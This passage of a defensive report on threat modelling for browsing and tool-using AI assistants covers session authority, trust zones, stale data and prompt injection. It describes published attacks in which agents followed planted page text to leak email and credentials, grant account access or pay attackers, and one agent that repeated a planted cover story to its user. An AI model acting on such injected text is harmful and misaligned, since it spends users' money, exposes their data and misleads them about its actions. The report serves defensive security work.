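# Threat modelling for tool-using and browser-based AI assistants: untrusted observations, stale data and the authority to act

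## How a browsing or tool-using assistant works and what a threat model must cover

An AI assistant that browses the web or calls tools is a language model joined to a program that carries out the model's requests, such as opening a page, clicking a button, submitting a form or looking up a date in the calendar. People use these assistants to shop, book travel and administer accounts, often in a browser where they have already signed in. The assistant therefore reads text written by strangers while it can spend its user's money.

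Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system could harm the people who rely on it. In *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers*, a talk from the web standards body W3C, Onofri (2025) describes it as defining the system, identifying threats and the attacks that result, choosing responses, and continuously revalidating all of this. Onofri takes the procedure from the security author Adam Shostack, who reduces it to four questions: what the system is, how it could fail, how its makers will respond, and whether they did the work well enough.

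Suppose a user types this request during an ordinary browsing session, with no system compromised: "Book the Lisbon flight on this airline's site if it costs at most $600, with my saved card." The user is signed in to the airline's site. The flight page shows a fare and a booking button, with reviews from other customers and a framed advertisement from another company's server further down. The user's mailbox is open in another tab.

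### Observing, deciding and acting

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who let Claude models operate a desktop, describes the loop in which the assistant works. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with one or more tool calls. The application runs those calls in its own environment and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the model replies with text alone. The model never connects directly to the browser. Ordinary code always sits between the model's output and the page, so a developer can add a gate there, which is a check outside the model that an action must pass.

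An observation is anything the assistant reads while working, including page text, screenshots, emails, tool results and stored memories. It observes web pages mainly through their structure and through screenshots. The browser keeps each page as a tree of elements, and a simplified version, the accessibility tree, lists the links, buttons and text boxes with their labels. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for a tool confined to web pages, describes a call that returns this tree as text and tags every element with a reference such as "ref_2". The model needs screenshots where the tree has gaps, as it does for interfaces drawn as graphics, embedded video and frames from other sites. On the airline's page, the fare and the reviews would probably arrive as text and the advertisement in a screenshot. All of this enters the same model input as the user's request.

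The model then reasons about what to do. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds, and the whole planning delay at anywhere from several seconds to tens of seconds. During this delay the page can keep changing as scripts run, timers fire and late content arrives from the network, and browsers offer no standard way for an outside program to freeze it. A faster model would shorten the delay but not remove it. The time between reading a fact and acting on it is the check-to-use gap, and security writers call the resulting flaw "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU).

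The assistant sends an action back to the page, either a click, a form submission or a tool call, and the form of the action affects how it can go wrong. A click at screen coordinates lands on whatever is at that spot when the click arrives. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and partly covers the area a reader would click, so a click planned a moment earlier opens the advertisement. A click on an element reference still reaches that element if the layout shifts. Anthropic tells developers to return an error if the element is gone, and the model then reads the page again.

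An action can also be a script. OpenAI's developer guide to computer use recommends this approach for GPT-6 Astra, which writes code to operate the interface and can combine several actions with loops and conditions in one call. Claude can likewise return a batch of actions, such as click, type and press Enter. Because a batch can finish a multi-step operation within one turn, Anthropic advises developers who require human confirmation of consequential actions to make that check before each action in the batch. One pass through the loop may include choosing a flight, choosing a card and paying, so a threat model that counts turns will miss some of these actions.

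### Sessions and origins

The airline accepts the assistant's clicks because the assistant works in the browser where the user signed in. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, mostly retains no information from one request to the next, so servers use cookies to maintain a session. *Cookies*, the current draft of the internet standard (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), defines them as state that a server stores in the browser for this purpose. After the user signs in, the browser attaches the cookie to later requests, including the assistant's, and the server treats them all as the user's.

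The result is session authority, the power to act as the user that comes from being signed in, whatever the task. The session is equally valid to the airline's server whether the assistant books the flight to Lisbon or three seats to Porto, and the cookie has no field for the $600 limit.

Browsers keep sites apart by origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port. Two pages under http://example.com/ share an origin, but https://example.com/ and http://www.example.com/ each have a different one. Under the same-origin policy, scripts from one origin generally cannot read content from another, though a page may display another origin's document in a frame and send requests to other origins. The airline can therefore carry an advertisement without the advertiser's script reading the passenger form, and neither company's scripts can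 read the mailbox in the next tab.

The policy protects an assistant's user much less than it protects someone browsing by hand, for two reasons. First, an origin identifies the server that sent the content but gives little information about who wrote it. Barth gives the example of universities where many students publish pages under one host and so share an origin. Similarly, the airline's reviews come from the airline's origin, but strangers wrote them. This is tolerable in an ordinary browser as long as the site keeps scripts out of the reviews, because plain text and images can't run code. Second, a language model reads plain text and images and may act on them.

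The other reason is that the policy restricts scripts, and the assistant is not a script. It can read a page on one origin and then act on another. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026), an experimental study of browser agents in signed-in sessions, calls the agent "itself a channel between origins that the browser otherwise separates". In the flight example, a sentence in a review could cause the assistant to send a message from the user's mailbox.

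### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in an observation that the model treats as an instruction even though it did not come from the user. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes follows instructions found in page content even when they conflict with the developer's own. The company trains its models to resist this and runs classifiers over what the browser returns. It still recommends using a dedicated low-privilege account for any task that needs a login and requiring human confirmation for actions that change the account.

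Injected text need not look like an attack. Hossen used two-sentence notes worded like routine office messages. One note, on a page the agent had to summarise, claimed that work was held up until an access request was approved. It contained no instruction to disregard the user's task. Agents without a defence followed it and gave a third party access to the user's account.

The damage in that case depended on an older weakness, which Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* from experience at the time-sharing company Tymshare. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in the system directory where it was stored, because it kept usage statistics there. Anyone running the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write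 because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

It is hard to say which line of code was wrong. The debugging feature was correct when it was written and became dangerous only when someone later gave the compiler its extra permission. Forbidding output to the system directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive file names would have needed constant upkeep. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own permission and its caller's, and had no way to state which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses one party's authority on an object that another party chose, without checking that the authority should apply to that object.

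An assistant in a signed-in browser fits the description closely. It gets its authority to pay from the session and the name of the item to buy from the page. An outsider can choose that item through prompt injection, but also in other ways. Hardy's compiler, for example, accepted a file name through a feature meant for file names, without any hidden instruction. Even with no attacker present, an assistant that misreads a table of flights can buy the wrong ticket with its user's money. A perfect filter for injected text would therefore solve only part of the problem.

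### What goes into a threat model

A threat model for the flight task starts with its assets, the things worth protecting. These include the airline account, the contents of the mailbox and the money available through the saved card. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) adds login credentials, session tokens and the keys that programs use to call online services, all of which make impersonation possible. The list should also include getting the user onto the right plane at an acceptable price, which inventories of secrets tend to leave out.

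A threat model must also define the adversary precisely. Hossen's adversary can write text on one page that the agent reads, can link to pages that any visitor could open, and knows which defence is in place. This adversary cannot alter the user's task, the model, the browser or the network, and has no session in the user's account. The attack succeeds when the service completes an access-granting action that the user's task did not authorise. Jiang and colleagues assume an adversary who runs a whole website, including its scripts, timers and server responses, but injects no instructions. Their attack succeeds when a click does something other than what the page implied when the agent read it.

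The two studies examine much the same loop, but a defence against one adversary may not stop the other. For example, scanning page text for suspicious instructions will not catch a price that rises at the wrong moment. The flight example needs a third variant because Hossen's adversary writes on a different origin from the service under attack, whereas a reviewer writes on the airline's own origin.

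The threat model must also state which components are assumed to be trustworthy. In the flight example, these might be the browser, the application code that runs the tool calls, and the airline's payment server. If the airline were dishonest, the analysis would have to start again. A trust boundary exists wherever data or control passes between parts that different parties control or that deserve different levels of trust. A review crosses one when it enters the language model's input, and a payment request crosses one when it leaves for the airline. A full threat model lists every such crossing in a table. The last step is to describe the attacks that could cross each boundary and the controls that would stop them.

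Published frameworks help make a threat model complete. Onofri divides an agentic browser into application, model, infrastructure and data, and tells modellers to look hardest at the points where outside material enters: the user's input, other agents and plugins, and the web. Mudryi and colleagues, who present their work as the first end-to-end threat model for browsing agents, use seven layers. Such inventories are good for finding overlooked components, such as a log server, but less useful for deciding whether the assistant should be allowed to take a particular action at a given moment.

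### Three questions about every action

That decision depends on three questions: who could have written the data behind the action, whether the data is still true, and whether anyone authorised this exact action. The first concerns provenance, the record of who wrote the data or could have influenced it. The second concerns freshness, which is whether an observation or a permission still holds at the moment of use. The questions are independent, so a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to another.

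If the assistant reloads the flight page just before booking, the page will be current, but it may include a review that someone posted a minute ago to steer readers towards a costlier ticket. Reloading does not protect the assistant from hostile text.

Even if the assistant ignores the reviews and takes the fare only from the airline's own price field, the fare may change before the assistant acts on it. Jiang and colleagues tested this case. Agents were told to buy a ticket at $600 or less, and the price was $500 when they read the page but $700 when they clicked. All ten open-source agents tested failed. Permission can also become out of date, because the user may type "never mind, I'll take the train" while the model is still choosing its next action.

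Finally, an action can fall outside what the user asked for even when the data is genuine and current and the session is valid. Hossen tested this by giving agents a task that authorised access to an account named Billing Workspace Archive, while the page showed a request for Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an approval for the wrong account in all five of its runs. GPT-5.5 submitted none in eight runs and reported the mismatch. These are small numbers from a single set of pages, and both companies have since released newer models. But they show that a valid session doesn't establish that the action has the right target, and that whether the mismatch is caught can depend on the model. On the airline's site, the equivalent is booking a seat on the wrong date with a valid login and a working card.

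Each question needs its own remedy, and the remedies can interfere with each other. Rereading the page just before the click guards against a stale price, but it also gives malicious text in a review another chance to reach the model. Asking the user to confirm the purchase establishes who authorised it, but the fare can change while the user decides. The sample code in OpenAI's guide handles a small version of this conflict. It permits a left click only inside one named control, and it repeats this check immediately before the click because, as a comment explains, the page may have changed since approval. The second check is ordinary code that compares the click's position with the control's current position, so the model doesn't read any page text during the check.

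## How to list an assistant's trust boundaries

A developer can find an assistant's trust boundaries in four steps, using a spreadsheet and access to the assistant's configuration:

1. List the components and who controls each one.
2. List every tool the model can call.
3. For each tool, draw the data flow it creates: what it brings into the model's input and what it sends out.
4. For each flow, record who could have written the data, how fast the data can change, and what authority it can reach.

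The authority a flow can reach consists of the sessions, payment cards and permissions the assistant could use after reading the data, which is usually far more than the task needs.

### Components and tools

In *Claude in Chrome*, the security vendor Zenity Labs took apart the beta of Anthropic's browser extension and found four components: a background process that keeps state and directs the assistant, scripts that the extension inserts into web pages to read and click, a side panel where the user types, and a connection to Anthropic's servers. Zenity treats each as a separate trust boundary. For example, the inserted scripts work on pages that strangers may have written, while the side panel belongs to the extension.

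The researchers then extracted the tool list from the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Besides the expected tools for reading pages and clicking, the list included three meant for web developers. One lists a tab's network requests, one reads the messages that pages write to the browser's debugging console, and one runs JavaScript in the open page. The network tool leaves out headers and message bodies, but Zenity Labs warn that it can still expose login tokens and session identifiers. A threat model based only on the user interface would probably have omitted all three tools.

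The extension also always runs with the user's logins, and the researchers found no setting to change this. Each tool's authority entry must therefore cover every site where the user has signed in.

A flow belongs on the list unless code prevents it. In its "ask before acting" mode, the extension shows the user a plan that includes the domains it expects to visit. The researchers approved a plan to summarise a page, but Claude also opened Wikipedia, which was not in the plan. Because the model can depart from an approved plan, approval does not remove any flow from the list.

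An assistant may also be able to use a secret it cannot see. Browser Use, the open-source agent that Mudryi and colleagues examined, can give the model placeholders instead of passwords, and ordinary code swaps in the real values just before an action runs. The company hosting the model never receives the password, but the model still chooses where the placeholder goes. Mudryi and colleagues found that injected text could extract credentials anyway, and they scored the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Similarly, the model in the flight example can spend money with the saved card even though it may never see the number.

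### Four zones and four kinds of flow

The third step can produce dozens of flows. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) offers one way to sort them. In it, the security firm Trail of Bits describes its attacks on several browsers with built-in assistants. The firm doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure.

Its model has four trust zones, which are parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. The chat context is the assistant's software on the user's side, with the conversation history. Third-party servers host the language model when another company runs it. Browsing origins are the websites the user deals with, and each is a separate zone holding its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages and documents. Tools move data between these zones,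 and the firm groups the unwanted movements into four classes of violation:

| Class | Where the data goes | Typical tools |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | Fetching a page, attaching a PDF |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | From a browsing origin into the chat context, and on to the model's host | Reading a signed-in page or the browsing history |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | From the chat context into a browsing origin | Logging the user in, adding to the history |
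| CTX_OUT ("context out") | From the chat context to the external network | Any web request, including indirect ones such as clicks |

The serious harm comes from combinations of these flows, most of which are also part of normal work. For example, an assistant can't summarise an email without bringing private data into the chat context.

INJECTION alone can produce false answers. Trail of Bits placed text in a public code snippet and in a PDF, and assistants that read them told the user that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon or recommended a company that does not exist. One version also made the assistant give a harmless description if the user asked for a summary, so a summary would not have revealed the injected text. On the airline's site, a review with a false account of baggage fees could influence the purchase without involving any other tool.

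INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN produced a silent login to the attacker's account. The malicious page contained a "magic link", a web address that signs in whoever opens it. When the user asked for a summary, the assistant opened the link, which signed the browser in as the attacker. A user who did not notice might then enter private information into that account, such as passport details in the flight example. A filter that looks for data leaving in a suspicious request would miss this, because the user enters the data themselves.

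An attacker can steal data only if the assistant can send it out. INJECTION and CTX_OUT together let an attacker leak the conversation by making the assistant put data from the chat into a web address and open it. With CTX_IN as well, the attacker can also steal data from any site where the user is signed in. In one test, an assistant read the user's name from a signed-in service and sent it out. Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which one site makes the browser send a request to another with the user's cookies attached.

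Restricting the assistant to well-known sites did not stop data from leaking. The firm leaked data by having the assistant look up made-up subdomains of a permitted site, which anyone watching unencrypted name lookups can read. It also used rare search terms, which an attacker can monitor through Google's reporting tool for site owners. A developer filling in the list should therefore count every tool that causes any network request as a way for data to leave.

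The zones are too coarse to separate content from the same origin. In another attack, the firm sent a hostile direct message to an Instagram user. When the user later asked the assistant for a summary, it gave away contact names or snippets of other messages. A boundary around Instagram would not have separated the hostile message from the stolen data. The airline's fares and reviews also share an origin, which is why the procedure includes listing possible writers and not just the site.

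The model also doesn't represent time or the user's intention. A fare read ten minutes ago takes the same path between the same zones as one read just now, and a wrong booking takes the same path as a correct one.

### The audit of Comet

Trail of Bits had already used a simpler map when Perplexity hired it to test Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant, before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the testers applied the firm's threat-modelling process, TRAIL, and found two primary trust zones. These were the user's machine, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. The tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history created paths between the two zones, and the testers looked for attacks along those paths.

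In all five attacks they built, the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the user's Gmail messages ended up on the attacker's server. To persuade the assistant, the pages presented their instructions as part of the summarising job, a security check, a system message or a message from the user, often in combination.

In several of the attacks, a page got the assistant to read the user's email without openly requesting it. Instructions on the page told the assistant to visit a second page on the attacker's server and copy the text there, and that second page redirected the browser to Gmail. The assistant then copied the inbox as if it were the attacker's own text and submitted it. The list of flows must therefore record where a request ends up, which may differ from the address the model requested. A check written in code can also get the destination wrong. Mudryi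 and colleagues found a flaw, which they scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, in Browser Use's check for permitted domains. The check misread addresses containing a username and password, so it could approve one site while the browser went to another.

Another of the Comet attacks used two web pages. The first contained a fake user message giving the assistant permission to share private data with the attacker's site, and the second contained instructions that used that permission. Text from the external network thus replaced the user's request. The assistant could reliably tell the two apart only with a record, kept outside the model, of who wrote each piece of text.

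Oddly, when the testers corrected accidental spelling mistakes in one attack, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. The assistant's own judgement can't count as a trust boundary if it depends on the attacker's spelling.

The tests date from April 2025, and Perplexity's security lead says Trail of Bits helped close the gaps before launch. Trail of Bits do not report how many attempts each attack took, so the audit shows that the attack paths existed but not how often an attack would succeed. The two-zone map was enough to find these paths. However, Gmail and the attacker's page both reached the assistant through the user's browser, and only the later four-zone model puts them in separate zones.

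### Deciding what to trust

Both maps require the designer to decide which components to trust, and the decision depends on what the designer is trusting them to do. The four-zone model puts the language model's host in a separate zone for secrecy, because data sent there leaves the user's control. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as untrusted for a different reason. Hostile page text may have influenced anything the model writes, including the summary a user sees before approving an action.

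One browser-assistant system treats the model's reasoning and text as untrusted, along with page content and button labels. It trusts the user's typed instruction, the code that reads pages and performs actions, and the browser's own interface outside the web page. For example, a button labelled "Save draft" might submit a money transfer to a stranger, with the recipient and amount in hidden fields. An approval prompt based on the label would ask the user to approve saving a draft. The system instead reads the form and shows the real recipient and amount in the browser's interface, which the page cannot alter.

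They also trust the values in the form, but only as an accurate record of what the browser is about to send. A hostile page can choose those values, so they may not be what the user wants to send. The record is also accurate only at the moment of reading, since a page can rewrite a field between approval and submission. In the airline example, the form may contain just a code for the chosen fare. If so, the price is on the airline's server and reading the form won't reveal it.

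Some browsers instead give the assistant much of the trust that the browser itself has. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) explain that an assistant may need to see across origins, as the browser does, to include frames from other sites in a summary or to combine information from several tabs. But they object that developers have hardened browsers over decades, while security for agents is "just in its infancy".

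A third design, which Mudryi and colleagues recommend, divides the assistant into a planner, which makes decisions from trusted input only, and an executor, which handles everything else. A monitor keeps raw page text away from the planner. The planner can be trusted more because no stranger's words reach it directly. But it can't react to a notice on the page, such as a warning that the flight is full, unless the monitor passes the notice on in a safe form.

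When an assistant can pay from a signed-in session, the safer default is to treat the model as untrusted. This adds some unnecessary checks if the model turns out to be reliable, but the user may lose money if the designer trusts a model that strangers can influence.

### What general checklists add

Once the flows are written down, a modeller can check each one against a published list of threats. Microsoft's STRIDE names six kinds: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Repudiation, which means denying an action afterwards, is easy to forget. Because the assistant acts in the user's session, the airline's records won't show whether the user or the assistant booked the wrong flight, so the assistant needs its own log.

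Mudryi and colleagues argue that STRIDE-based methods have concentrated on attacks against the model itself, such as poisoned training data, while the threats to a browsing agent come through web content. Their criticism concerns how people have applied STRIDE to machine learning, and the six categories still fit browser flows reasonably well. For example, a review that causes the assistant to spend the passenger's money is elevation of privilege.

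They chose the seven-layer framework MAESTRO, which has a different weakness. They place page text, screenshots and cookies together in its data layer. Strangers may have written the page text, while the cookies give access to the user's accounts, so a modeller who marks boundaries only between layers will miss the important boundary between the two.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), from a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is most useful for finding rows missing from a table of trust boundaries. It introduced ten categories of risk and tied most of them to real incidents. It has a category for each of four things that a diagram of a browser can easily leave out: stored memories, third-party tools, messages from other agents and the user's own trust in a confident explanation. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026)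 gives an example that crosses two of the categories. An assistant relying on a poisoned memory tells a finance employee that a supplier payment has passed its checks, and the employee approves the fraudulent payment.

In the next stage, when a team plans its tests, MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, helps the team understand how attackers chain their steps together.

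STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP list are all weak on freshness. The OWASP list does cover stale permission. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a vendor's summary, the category for identity and privilege abuse includes permission that is checked at the start of a workflow but no longer holds by the end. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* also places check-to-use flaws in this category. But none of Sotiropoulos's ten definitions covers a stale fact, such as a fare that has risen since the assistant read it. STRIDE and ATLAS miss this case because they classify what an attacker does, and an ordinary fare increase involves no attacker.

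OWASP's more detailed standard for verifying AI systems also focuses on keeping permissions current, rather than the facts behind them. Its chapter *Orchestration and Agentic Action* requires each approval to apply to exact parameters, work only once and expire after a set time. joe-b-security's *TOCTOU Race Conditions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a review of the chapter found no rule for two agents working on the same data at once. In the post's example, a refund agent reads an account and finds it in order. A fraud agent starts to freeze the account 80 milliseconds later, but the refund agent sends out $4,800 at 150 milliseconds, and the freeze takes effect only at 200. Both agents worked correctly, and the final record shows a frozen account, as it should. OWASP's project accepted a new requirement to cover such cases.

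Researchers have also only recently begun to study check-to-use flaws in agents built on language models. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which presents itself as the first study of these flaws, calls them "largely unexplored". For now, modellers have to work out for themselves how fast each piece of data can change. Writing about threat modelling in general, Onofri similarly warns against importing ready-made models without checking the results.

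### The table for the flight booking

The table below applies the four steps to the request to book a Lisbon flight for at most $600. In this example, the airline is honest. The assistant works in the user's signed-in browser, can open any web address, saves memories between sessions and asks for approval before it pays.

| Boundary | Possible writers | How fast it can change | Authority within reach |
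|---|---|---|---|
| User's request → model | The user | Whenever the user has second thoughts | Sets the limits: one Lisbon flight, at most $600, the saved card |
| Fare and flight details → model | The airline | At any moment, including while the model reasons | Determines what the card pays for |
| Reviews → model | Any customer | With each new or edited review | None of their own, but every tool if the model follows them |
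| Advertisement → model | The advertiser and its ad network | On each load and while the page is open | As for reviews; it can also cover the spot the assistant is about to click |
| Mailbox → model | Anyone who knows the user's email address | With each new message | As for reviews, plus private mail and sign-in links |
| Saved memories → model | The user, the assistant, and the authors of pages it read earlier | Memories stay the same while the facts change | Passenger details and choice of card |
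| Model input → model's host | Everyone above | The copy stays the same when the original changes | The host can read everything in it |
| Model output → code that runs the tools | The model and, indirectly, everyone above | Often seconds out of date on arrival | Every tool and every signed-in site |
| Tool code → other websites | The model picks the address, and the site can redirect it | A redirect can change between visits | Cookies for each signed-in site; data can leave in the address |
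| Tool code → airline's page | The model picks the button, and the airline's scripts determine what it does | Until the click lands | The airline session |
| Approval prompt → user | Trusted code, or the model and the page if they supply the wording | The fare can change while the user decides | Permission to pay |
| Browser → airline's payment service | The airline's form, as the assistant filled it in | Until the payment goes through | The saved card |

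The easiest improvement is to delete rows. Booking this flight doesn't require the mailbox, so the assistant could run in a separate browser profile that is signed in only to the airline. That removes the mailbox row. The row for other websites remains, but there are no longer any cookies there worth stealing. Trail of Bits recommend this kind of isolation but concede that it takes away much of the convenience, since the user must sign in again wherever the assistant needs an account. The inconvenience is small for a single purchase.

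The rows for reviews and fares will remain, because the assistant has to read the airline's page. A developer could keep the reviews out of the model's input by passing on only the parts of the page that the airline writes. The fare needs a different check, which belongs in the last row, where code outside the model can compare the amount with the $600 limit as the payment goes through.

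## How text on a page turns into an action

When the assistant opens the flight page, the application combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and the page, including its reviews, into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. In *What Guides the Agent?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the next step as a function, y = F(q, C), where q is the user's request, C is everything that came from outside, and y is the tool call the model produces. The function doesn't limit C to supplying facts, so text from the page can change which tool the model calls and what values it passes.

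Text on a page influences a model's actions through attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to earlier ones. For every token it produces, the model computes weights over its input as softmax(QKᵀ/√d). Q represents the information needed at that point, K represents what each earlier token offers, d is the length of those representations, and softmax rescales the scores to add up to one. The formula has no term for who wrote a token. When Gao and colleagues plotted the weights during a successful attack, they found peaks over the user's request, the tool the model called and the attacker's instruction.

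Applications use markers to show where text came from, with one opening the user's turn and another opening a tool result. Developers train models to give tool results less authority, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and the training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. A database can accept a command and its data separately, so that a customer's name never runs as a command. A language model lacks this separation because it interprets the data and chooses the action in one computation.

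A recent regression suggests how much models depend on the markers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every published injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users had pasted into their own messages. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a possible explanation. A web page arrives marked as a tool result, while a pasted email sits inside the user's message, where the model can judge it only by its wording. A threat model should therefore not assume that the user wrote everything in their request, because a friend may have written an itinerary that the user pasted in.

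The assistant can't ignore every instruction on a page. An airline's booking form, for example, may include instructions to enter the passenger's surname as it appears in their passport and to accept the fare rules, and the booking will fail if the assistant doesn't follow them. The assistant has to judge which instructions serve the user's task, and attackers exploit that judgement.

### Where hostile text can sit

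In a post on defending its browser agent, Anthropic says every web page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script is a possible route for malicious instructions. These routes differ in who can use them and what the user would notice.

| Channel | How the text gets there | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Visible comments and reviews | Anyone with an account on the site posts them | All of it, after enough scrolling |
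| Hidden page elements | The page's author moves text off-screen or puts it in metadata meant for machines | Nothing |
| Images and advertisements | Someone draws words into a picture, which the model reads in a screenshot | The picture, though the words may be faint |
| Link addresses | Whoever creates the link puts words in the address | A long address that few people read |
| Attachments | The sender writes the document | The document, but perhaps not all of its text |
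| Tool descriptions | The maker of a third-party tool describes what it does | Usually nothing |
| Tool results | Anyone who can edit a record, file or calendar entry that the tool returns | Often only the assistant's summary |

Filters tend to cover one channel and miss others. Removing invisible elements from a page doesn't stop hostile instructions in a review, which don't need to be hidden because the assistant is supposed to read reviews. A scanner that reads only a page's text won't find words inside a picture. Browsers don't send the part of an address after a # sign to the website's server, so filters on the server can't catch hostile text placed there.

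The model reads tool descriptions before it opens any page, because it uses them to choose a tool. A hostile description can therefore influence a task that never uses the tool it describes. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

### Why a plausible step works better than a command

In the crudest injections, the attacker orders the model to abandon its task and do something else. In a task-aligned injection, the attacker presents the harmful action as something the task requires. On the flight page, a crude attacker would demand a payment to a stranger, while a subtler one would describe the same payment as a fee for holding the fare.

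Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, isolates the effect of this disguise with paired trials that request the same dangerous action and differ only in framing. Ordinary code scores each trial and counts the attack as successful if the model issues an unauthorised tool call or outputs a planted marker string that shows it followed the injection. The table gives the share of trials in which each model attempted the action.

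| Model | Crude framing | Task-aligned framing | Trial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.283 | 1.000 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.000 | 0.571 | 70 |
| Mistral Large | 0.027 | 0.459 | 74 |

The increases are far too large to be due to chance. A tester who used only crude attacks would have given Gemma a perfect score.

The disguise doesn't always raise the attempt rate. With Latam-GPT, a model adapted for Latin America, the rate rose from 0.320 to 0.520 in English but fell from 0.240 to 0.040 in Spanish. Mellafe Zuvic ran a compressed copy of that model without its normal tool-calling feature, so the Spanish result may reflect trouble formatting calls rather than better judgement.

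A separate test of 27 models used only task-aligned attacks. The 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action at a mean rate of 0.603, against 0.189 for the 15 flagships. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at a rate of 0.980, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Both groups had outliers with high rates, and the comparison has no confidence interval. Developers often choose cheap models for high-volume work, so an assistant may run on a weaker model than the one in its maker's headline results.

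All of these figures count attempts in a sandbox, where the harness blocked every real payment and message. In a deployed assistant, the damage would depend on the checks between the model's output and the payment service. The paired trials also used only attacks by one author, one delivery route and single-turn tasks. The gap between price tiers may already be narrowing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports a marked improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October.

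*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models and 40 tasks, found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the results, or 15.4% under a simpler automatic rule. Models explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs. GPT-5 often treated instructions planted in files and tool results as prerequisites for the task and carried them out along with the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checks only whether the task was done could easily miss the attack.

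Stronger models can fall for the same disguise. The security vendor Reco planted a note in a customer database that Claude Fable 5 was reading. Fable 5 had refused cruder attacks, but it followed this note and looked up an unrelated sales deal. It told the user that the search was to avoid interfering with an existing deal, repeating the note's cover story as its own reason.

The likely reason is that training against injections teaches a model to distrust text that looks like an attack, and a false prerequisite looks like the real ones the model must follow. Researchers have started to build separate tests for these attacks. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), for example, is a benchmark of "task-tampering" attacks, which interfere with the user's own task. On the airline's site, such an attack might only persuade the assistant to choose a more expensive flight, and no tool call would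 look out of place.

### Tests on real browsers and attacks on real sites

In June 2026, the security firm LayerX tested another disguised attack on six AI browsers and extensions, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. The attack used a page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). Once an assistant accepted that wrong answers were fine, it treated the exercise as a game in which the usual rules didn't apply. The game's next step redirected it to the user's signed-in code repository. All six assistants copied login credentials from the repository and sent them to the attacker, and none flagged a violation of its rules.

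The "credentials" were a harmless text file that LayerX had planted. The demonstration shows that the route existed in six products but doesn't give a success rate. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic tried a fix that failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller vendors did not reply.

Criminals have also begun to plant such text on public websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises two campaigns that Zscaler's research team documented in July 2026. In both, the attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents would find their sites, and hid instructions off-screen or in structured metadata, which machines read as trusted context.

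One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. In hidden text, the attacker told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, with payment going to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. This is task-aligned injection outside the laboratory, and the price was low enough that an agent might pay without asking its user. Zscaler ran its own agent against the site with 26 models, and four of them made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini.

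The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told agents to treat it as the authoritative version. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake as legitimate only when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site as a reference, no model was fooled. Zscaler ran these tests in a sandbox too, so they measure how susceptible the models are, not how much money the criminals made.

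### Defences inside the model

Developers have four main ways to make the model itself harder to fool. The easiest is to mark untrusted text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version, spotlighting, which isolates untrusted input so that the model can recognise it. In one variant, the application inserts an unusual character between the words of a web page and tells the model that text in this form is only data. This is harder for an attacker to imitate than a label at the start and end. However, the method only works if the model treats the marked text as data, and marking doesn't make a false statement about, say, a booking fee less believable.

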